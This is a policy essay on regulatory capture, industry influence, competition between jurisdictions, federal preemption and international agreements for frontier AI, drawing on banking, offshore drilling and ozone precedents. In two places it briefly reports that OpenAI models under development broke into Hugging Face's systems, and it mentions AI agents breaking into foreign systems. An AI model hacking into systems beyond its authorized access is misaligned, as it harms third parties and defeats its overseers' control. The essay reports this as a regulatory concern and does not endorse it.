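The European Commission can fine a large developer more than a billion dollars, but only if its officials understand the evidence well enough to build a case and are willing to bring it. A regulator might lack people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one, or it might see its job much as the companies do. These failures look alike from outside because in both cases the regulator accepts what companies tell it.

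### What capture means

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of the second failure. Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry wants things only the state can provide, such as barriers to new competitors, and can offer politicians votes and money in return. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

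In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) accept that capture is a real danger but argue that people allege it far more often than they prove it. For example, scholars often quote an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the regulator would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. The letter records only what Olney expected, so it can't prove that the regulator later favored the railroads.

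*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion by Moss and Carpenter, distinguishes weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule would bring the public $500 million a year in benefits and cost $200 million, for a net gain of $300 million. If industry influence removes $100 million of the benefits, capture is weak, because the rule is worse than it should be but still worth having. If influence removes $400 million, capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule. In general, capture is strong when it causes a loss greater than the net gain the rule would otherwise bring.

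Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think companies now try to weaken or remove rules ("corrosive capture") more often than they try to use rules against competitors. Both judgments rest on case studies, mostly of American agencies.

To measure *C*, somebody has to define the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, judging an agency against the purpose of the statute it enforces. That works less well if companies have already weakened the statute. California's emergency office could apply SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident perfectly and still miss the incidents that legislators removed from it.

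Companies can influence officials through money, the prospect of a job, information that only the companies have, and a shared outlook. The last two don't require wrongdoing. An official who talks to a developer's engineers every day may sincerely come to believe that what suits the developer suits the public. Without that contact, though, the official will know very little about frontier AI. Reiss (2014) argues that calling close relationships "capture" prejudges them as bad and obscures their benefits.

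### Two supervisors for the same bank

A regulator that finds few problems may be lenient, or the companies it supervises may be well run. American banking offers a way to tell the difference. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the mid-1990s the two have usually alternated, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition.

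*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%, although both were applying the same rules. State supervisors also made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

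Under the stricter supervisor, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits, while their lending growth did not detectably change. Banks were also more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal supervisors had rated them much more harshly than state supervisors had. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of such trouble. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this pattern does not prove that leniency caused the trouble.

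The reasons for the leniency are less clear. In the abstract of a January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues listed capture by industry as one partial explanation. In the 2013 version, they instead emphasized concern for the local economy and a shortage of staff and money, and reported no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. State supervisors were most lenient relative to federal ones when local unemployment was high, which is when banks probably needed the most scrutiny.

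California could have a similar problem. Several frontier developers are based there, and the state depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. Even an official who had taken nothing from a developer might hesitate to order a shutdown during a downturn. A second, stricter regulator would help less if the two took turns examining developers than if they examined them together. When banks moved from joint examinations to alternating ones, their ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

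### The offshore drilling regulator

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was responsible for drilling safety. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue, which was usually more than $10 billion a year. Delaying drilling for safety reasons therefore meant less money for the Treasury.

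The month after the explosion, the department's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there and reported no violations. Many of the officials and oil workers had known each other since childhood. A newspaper columnist called MMS a "rubber stamp" for BP, the company drilling the well.

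The gifts are weak evidence about the disaster, because most dated from before 2007. The agency's lack of resources probably matters more. In the Gulf, it had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities, or one for every 55 facilities, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast. Its budget had not kept pace as companies moved into deeper and more dangerous water. According to the national commission that investigated the spill, MMS had tried for about two decades to require every operator to write a plan for managing safety risks. Industry opposition and skeptical political appointees repeatedly delayed the rule, and the agency completed it only after the spill.

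Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarize, found that pressure on MMS came from voters and elected politicians who wanted more drilling, as well as from companies. Congress had also given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. Replacing every inspector who had taken a gift would not have changed either the pressure or the conflicting aims. The Interior Department later split leasing, revenue and safety among three bodies.

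The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict, because it both promotes the use of AI and enforces the rules on it. The British and American government institutes that test models are not regulators, but both belong to departments that also promote the technology industry. An official responsible for both promotion and oversight may find it easier to present a new data center as a success than a prevented accident.

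### How AI companies influence officials

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence in the United States. Their interviewees most often mentioned these methods:

| Method | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
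| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research centers |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know better than anyone in government, and compared arguing with them to debating the military about its own statistics.

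Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and included nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models, so company staff might have described the same meetings differently. The United States also had no frontier AI law to enforce at the time, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies influence legislators than of how they influence regulators.

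*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence. The researchers worked from news articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This method is good for cataloging techniques, but it can't establish how often those techniques change a rule.

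In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the theory that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, and civil society groups included 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Individuals were the only group that cited less than businesses.

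Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. That conclusion is reasonable, but the study counted citations, which usually point to material that officials could have found themselves. A count of citations would miss a developer's main advantage, which is its unpublished test results and incident records. The study also didn't measure whether officials followed the advice, and a regulator might read 50 well-referenced comments from universities and then rely on one private briefing from a company.

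### Moving between government and developers

The field is small enough that people who worked on Carnegie's November 2026 report on California's law now work for both AI developers and the state. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic. He helped lead the expert group that Governor Newsom consulted before SB 53, and wrote a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of its writers, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

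People also move between developers and the government institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave examples from politics, including Cédric O, a former French official who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

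None of these moves is evidence that anyone gave a company favorable treatment. Governments need people who have built frontier models, and almost all of those people have worked for developers. The danger is that officials know who their next employer is likely to be. There are so few frontier developers that an official who angers two or three of them may rule out much of the private job market.

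Research on other agencies gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that bank regulators were more likely to leave for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests banks wanted people who understood demanding rules, which would give officials a reason to be tough. Officials at an AI regulator could have both incentives, so the regulator should watch individual decisions instead of assuming that every departure is suspicious.

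### Staff, money and pay

The British AI Security Institute is probably the best-resourced of the three main government bodies. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised jobs paying up to about £145,000. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but only some of them worked on the most advanced models. It hired many of its technical specialists as contract staff, whose basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, less than a seventh of what the AI-focused political groups spent in the 2026 midterms.

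Leading developers have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and shares can be worth far more. The usual pay scale for American civil servants stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Even so, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that by most accounts the British and American institutes had hired capable experts who accepted lower pay to serve the public. Such hiring may get harder as developers' shares rise in value and the work becomes less novel.

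Political support doesn't guarantee a regulator enough money. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress often supported the controls, but the bureau was underfunded and had outdated computer systems.

A regulator's headcount matters less than whether qualified staff are free when a report arrives. Suppose an AI office has 20 people who can assess a frontier model, and a thorough assessment takes five of them three months. The office can do 16 assessments a year if those people do nothing else, or eight if half of them spend their time on guidance and correspondence. A regulator in that position has to accept most of what developers submit without thoroughly assessing it, even if no one has tried to influence it.

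### Is capture a reason not to regulate?

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that government involvement would probably make AI more dangerous, because governments neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, compete to build weapons and favor well-organized groups. Tabarrok's example is American environmental law, which activists won in the 1970s and which now obstructs clean energy projects while exempting some oil and gas drilling. On this view, even very successful AI safety campaigners may get laws that later work against their aims.

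In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that regulation often goes badly but thought that no regulation would be worse. He favored rules that are harder to capture, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Richard Ngo replied that strong regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

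Another commenter objected that companies are even more short-sighted than governments. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell their business for. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. But the price of a farm doesn't reflect the damage its pesticides do to the neighbors' wells. Similarly, a developer's share price reflects only the harm the developer expects to pay for, so the externality remains.

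In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues for relying on general law, such as the law on fraud and accidents, because companies like Google would shape any new rules to suit themselves. General law is harder for one industry to capture, but it leaves the gaps in liability that Shavell identified.

The main reply to these arguments is that leaving companies alone can also give them what they want. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that outcome, and Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. If companies mainly want fewer rules, abolishing an agency because they have weakened it would help them further. OpenAI's request for a tougher California law shows that some developers now want more regulation, so legislators have to watch for companies pushing for either more or fewer rules.

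This reply doesn't address Ball's further objection that a powerful AI regulator would attract lobbying from doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose jobs AI threatens, and that they might get it to block useful products. Limiting the regulator to severe risks would give these groups less to ask for. The case against regulation is strongest for an agency with wide discretion over decisions worth billions of dollars, such as a licensing authority, and much weaker for a duty to publish test results, which gives officials fewer favors to grant.

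### What can protect an agency

**Fees from developers** can pay for experts without a yearly fight over the budget. If New York's AI office needed $30 million a year, it could bill five developers $6 million each, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

But an agency can become dependent on those who pay it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, got more than a tenth of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Companies could also switch to this regulator by changing their legal form. Agarwal and colleagues cite a government inquiry's account that the lender Countrywide did so in 2007 after its previous regulators became stricter. An AI law should therefore make the fee compulsory and keep companies from choosing their regulator. Legislators attached promises of quick approval to drug fees, and they should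 not do the same with AI fees.

**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from joining a company they supervised until a set time after they leave government. They also discourage recruits. An engineer who could earn $500,000 at a developer but takes a $200,000 government job for three years gives up $900,000. If a two-year ban then keeps the engineer in another $200,000 job, the total rises to $1.5 million. A narrower rule would be better for most technical staff. They would have to stop working on a company's cases as soon as they discussed a job with it, and they could not represent it before their old agency for a year or two after leaving. The few officials who decide on fines and shutdowns could face a full ban, and the government could pay them while the ban lasts.

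**In-house technical staff** make an agency less dependent on companies' explanations. The government should pay them itself, since companies sometimes fund technical advisers in congressional offices, according to Wei and colleagues. Hiring everyone from two or three developers would bring in their assumptions along with their skills, so an agency also needs people from universities, security work and other safety regulators. Moss and Carpenter include an internal "devil's advocate" in their list of measures. At an AI agency, this person might have to argue that a developer's safety case is wrong before officials accept it. The role can become a formality, so the agency could track how often the objections lead to a new test.

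**A public advocate** would argue for people who can't afford lobbyists. Many American states already have an office that represents consumers when electricity companies want to raise prices. An AI advocate would need the right to read confidential incident reports and challenge a decision not to act on them. Without that access, it would have to argue from news articles against a developer with full test records. It would also compete with the regulator for the few experts available, so a small state might do better to share an advocate with others.

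When an agency **publishes its reasons**, outsiders can compare how it treats similar companies. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on their proposed rules, but this can be a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies rarely have to explain decisions to do nothing, although corrosive capture is most likely to show in those decisions. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz propose that the White House office that reviews new federal rules should examine inaction too.

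An AI regulator could publish how many incident reports it received, how many it investigated and why it closed each case, leaving out details that would help attackers or competitors. A legislative committee could read the full versions in private. Officials who planned to overlook a serious incident would then have to give a written reason that they would be willing to apply to other developers.

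## Deal with competing jurisdictions

Even a competent and independent regulator can act only against companies under its jurisdiction. If California or the EU adopts strict rules, developers might move their work somewhere with weaker ones. The government would then lose jobs and tax revenue without making anyone safer, and a government that expects this may never adopt the rules.

### Two opposite pressures

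Governments that compete for companies may keep loosening their rules, which critics call a race to the bottom. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm, spread evenly across the US population. California has about 12% of that population, so its residents would gain $60 million. If the rule had a 20% chance of driving away a developer that pays $400 million a year in state taxes, California would expect to lose $80 million and would reject the rule. The country as a whole would still be better off with the rule, because the developer would pay its taxes to another state.

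The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) that states competing for industry need not set standards too low, because the residents who breathe the dirtier air also get the jobs, and a state can weigh one against the other. That reasoning works for local pollution, but a frontier AI accident could hurt people anywhere, most of whom have no vote on the standards California sets for AI developers.

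Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in car emissions. Federal law let California set tougher limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars there. Once they had paid to develop cleaner cars, they had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress moved the national standards close to California's. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford found that companies similarly apply EU rules worldwide, although no treaty requires it.

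A company will follow one jurisdiction's rule worldwide only if that market is too valuable to leave, the government there can enforce the rule, and a separate version for that market would cost more than complying everywhere. Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in the EU. Following an EU rule for all its customers would cost $300 million, while building and maintaining a separate EU version would cost $500 million. The developer would follow the rule everywhere. If the separate version cost only $100 million, the developer would sell it in the EU and keep selling the old product elsewhere. If both options cost more than $2 billion, it would leave the EU.

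Developers can easily vary an AI product's features by country. In July 2024, Meta said it would release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, outside the EU but not within it, blaming unpredictable regulation. The underlying model is much harder to vary, because few developers would pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe. EU rules on protecting weights or testing for dangerous abilities are therefore more likely to spread beyond Europe than rules on what a chatbot may show its users.

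### Do strict rules drive industry away?

Most of the evidence comes from pollution control. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, net imports rose by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the imports they attributed to regulation were about 10% of the total growth in trade.

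Rema Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals and estimated that the Clean Air Act led those it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, where companies looking for the weakest rules might be expected to invest.

Companies can move within a country more easily than they can move abroad. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to tighten air-pollution controls with counties that did not. Over 15 years, the first group lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the second. The national loss was smaller, because some of those jobs moved to the less regulated counties. A state that regulates AI on its own could similarly lose AI development to other states.

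*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre, 2014), a review, concludes that these effects are real but small compared with other reasons for choosing a location, such as access to customers and skilled workers. But the effect on one industry can be large even when the average is small. In 2009 the United States cut the amount of lead it allows in the air by 90%. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, Mexican recycling plants produced more, and the health of babies born close to those plants got worse.

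Ederington, Levinson and Minier explain part of the difference in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005). Many heavily polluting industries, such as cement, are hard to move, so they stay even when rules are expensive to follow. Studying all industries together therefore understates how strongly a mobile industry would react to regulation.

A frontier AI company in San Francisco can already train a model on computers in Texas or the Persian Gulf. Moving its researchers would be harder, and American export controls limit where it can send advanced chips. If training abroad added $100 million to the price of a run, a developer would not do it to avoid $20 million of tests, but it might do it to avoid a three-month wait for a license if each month of delay cost it $300 million. The pollution studies are therefore somewhat reassuring about reporting duties and audits, which cost little compared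 with a training run, but much less so about rules that cause long delays.

### Rules on sale and rules on training

A government can regulate foreign developers that sell to customers in its jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. American drug regulators do something similar when they inspect foreign factories and block imports from those that fail. A rule on training, by contrast, applies to work inside the jurisdiction or to companies based there.

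| What the developer does | Does an EU rule on sale apply? | Does an EU rule on training within the EU apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in the EU and sells there | Yes | Yes |
| Trains abroad and sells in the EU | Yes | No |
| Trains in the EU and sells only elsewhere | No | Yes, until it moves the work |
| Trains abroad and uses the model only internally | No | No |

A rule on selling AI models can still influence training, because the government can block the sale of a model unless the developer shows how it tested the model and protected the weights. A developer could not avoid the rule by moving its data center. But the rule works only on developers who want European customers, and the government gets the evidence after training is over.

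The last row of the table is the most worrying. OpenAI's models had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a model under development can cause harm across borders as easily as a finished product can. Only governments that control the supply of chips, or in whose countries developers train models, can do much to prevent harm at this stage.

### One national rule or many

The United States has the same problem on a smaller scale, because states can compete for developers. A single federal rule would remove the temptation, but Congress could also use it to block stricter state laws (preemption). The federal proposals have changed a lot since 2025. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and, for the June draft, on Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

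| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force challenges them, and states with "onerous" laws lose access to some federal broadband money |
| March 20, 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
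| June 4, 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, by the same sponsors | No "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan's summary of a revised FRONTIER Act | A federal minimum, which more protective state laws may exceed |

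The main argument for a single federal rule is that companies can't efficiently follow fifty different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws with a federal one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

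The argument is also weaker for frontier developers than for ordinary businesses. Most state AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The three state frontier laws are so similar that a developer that complies with one has already done much of what the others require.

A better argument for a federal rule is that the harm crosses state lines, so a state that pays for strict enforcement gets only part of the benefit. That justifies a national minimum, but it justifies barring states from adding stricter rules only if those rules cause harm elsewhere, for example by delaying a useful model for the whole country.

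The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. For most of the country, these would be the first binding duties of their kind. But the July version would probably have stopped California from adding the independent testing that its advisers recommended in November. It might still have let states order a shutdown, because that power isn't on its list of barred subjects.

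With a federal minimum, California could go ahead with both. Broadband Breakfast asks whether this would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It would to a degree, though large developers may follow the strictest big state's rules everywhere, as carmakers did. Courts could also have trouble deciding which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but accept less detail than the federal government does. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by letting companies satisfy the federal and state rules separately, so that nobody has to rank them.

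The Clean Air Act offers a compromise on car emissions. California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter limits, and other states may copy California's limits exactly or keep the federal ones, so carmakers face at most two standards. An AI law could likewise let each state choose between the federal minimum and one stricter set of rules. But this arrangement depends on continued federal support. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions that revoked several of California's permissions, and the state sued.

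The revised bill is far from becoming law. Trahan had released only a summary of it by late November, and the July version was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The incoming Democratic majorities may prefer a minimum that states can exceed, but the president has asked for nearly the opposite and can veto the bill.

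### The argument from rivalry with China

Opponents of regulation often say that the United States can't risk restraining AI development while China races ahead. In 2025 OpenAI warned the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030."

In its strongest form, the argument against unilateral American restraint is that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, so a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. If military power comes to depend on the best models, the country that gets them first could dictate terms to everyone else, including on safety. China would not slow down just because the United States did, so American restraint would leave the danger in place and give control of it to a government that Americans can't vote out. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously can accept this argument, and may find it more convincing than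 someone who thinks AI is an ordinary product.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues that it requires three assumptions, all of them false.

Moving faster may not produce a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one measure shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Leads can erode because ideas spread through published research, employees who change jobs, and stolen or openly released weights.

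These figures are good evidence that leads were short in 2024, but the gap in test scores can shrink just because the tests have become too easy. The figures also come from before AI did much of the research at leading developers. Abiri concedes that giving up safety for a year's lead could be rational if that year brought a decisive advantage, which is what the other side expects.

Abiri disputes the claim that safety rules slow developers down a lot, arguing that well-designed rules can speed companies up. In a pilot of the American government's voluntary risk-management framework for AI, 67% of participants said it had streamlined their internal reviews. Financial companies in a British program for testing new products under supervision raised 15% more money. But participants in both programs chose to join, so the results are weak evidence about how a compulsory test would affect a developer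 that would rather skip it.

Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months, which shows that China also slows its own companies. But Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models later passed review within weeks, and uses this as evidence that oversight need not delay anything. Regulators may have become faster with practice, but the Baidu case still shows that a new approval system can cause a serious delay.

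Abiri is most convincing when arguing that being first does not necessarily make a country safer. A country that rushes could have its models stolen, in which case it would have funded its rival's weapons. It could also lose control of a model or make biological weapons easier to build, which would harm its citizens even if China were behind. Rules that protect model weights from theft help preserve a lead, so anyone worried about losing to China should support them, even if they cause some delay.

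*Regulate or Compete?*, a Navigating AI Risks newsletter article written soon after the release of GPT-4, gave an older reply that contradicts Abiri's. It argued that the United States was far enough ahead to regulate and still stay ahead, while Abiri argues that no lead lasts long enough to be worth the danger. The case for racing is therefore strongest when the US lead is small enough for a safety rule to erase but would be decisive if the United States kept it.

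Even then, the China argument applies only to rules that cause enough delay. If American developers are six months ahead, a rule that delays them by two weeks leaves them more than five months ahead, while one that delays them by nine months could put them behind. Supporters of the argument should say how long a lead they think matters and how much of it a particular rule would use up, but few do.

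China also regulates AI for its own reasons. Since January 1, 2026, its amended Cybersecurity Law has called for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, alongside state support for AI research and computing. The amendment sets out aims more than detailed duties, so it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities. But together with the security reviews that chatbots already have to pass, it shows that Chinese developers face some restraint.

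### How the ozone agreement held together

If neither side wants to slow down alone, a treaty could let them do it together. The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the substances the protocol first covered.

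Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Once most large economies had joined, a country outside the agreement would have lost its suppliers and export markets. This discouraged companies from moving production to a nonmember. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that covered those countries' additional expenses. China and India joined after the fund was set up.

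Companies could also replace CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1988 to stop making them and could sell the substitutes. The chemicals were worth eliminating even without a treaty. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reports that American officials estimated that eliminating them would cost the country about $21 billion. They valued the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at $3.6 trillion if the world acted together and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone.

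| What helped | Ozone agreement | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A trade penalty for staying out | A ban on trading CFCs with nonmembers | Possible, through advanced chips |
| Help for those who join | A fund for developing countries | No comparable fund; access to chips could play this role |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals that did the same jobs | None for the most capable models |
| A benefit from acting alone | Large and widely accepted | Disputed, and smaller if rivals continue |
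| A way to detect cheating | Air samples | Large data centers are visible, but the work inside them is not |

Violations of a CFC ban are easier to detect than violations of a limit on AI training would be. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists could sample the air without China's permission, but inspectors would need a government's permission to check what its data centers were training.

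### Proposals for an AI agreement

The trade penalty is the part of the ozone agreement that regulators could most easily copy for AI. Belfield proposed in 2024 that an international agency certify each country's rules on frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import advanced chips. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and record its owner, then conduct random audits to catch smuggling. This is more feasible than it sounds because, according to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

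China poses a serious difficulty for the plan. The United States already restricts chip exports there, so China has less to lose by staying out. To persuade China to join, the United States would have to offer chips it now withholds, and the people who most fear Chinese AI would object. Losing access to chips would also be a weaker penalty if China learned to make competitive ones or if developers needed fewer of them, which Belfield acknowledges could result from more efficient training. Belfield expects the plan's institutions to take years or decades to build.

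The EU is trying the more conventional route of a global AI pact. It renewed its push after the US midterms, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarizes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said it was pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and will probably happen again. Agreement would be easiest in the G7, but China isn't a member. It belongs to the G20 and the UN, where many more governments would have to consent. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes to work with the new Congress, though Congress can't negotiate a treaty for the president.

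Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The civil society groups that asked the EU to enforce its rules fully also want the EU to support the board. Such a body could help governments compare evidence even if it had no power to punish anyone.

Governments could start with protections that each would want anyway. A country that secures its developers' model weights against theft benefits even if no other country does the same, much as the United States would have benefited from giving up CFCs alone. Sharing reports of AI agents that break into foreign systems would also help both sides, and the country under attack could often confirm a report from its own records. An agreement to delay training would be much harder to reach, because a side that kept to it would lose if the other cheated, and neither could yet be sure of detecting the cheating.
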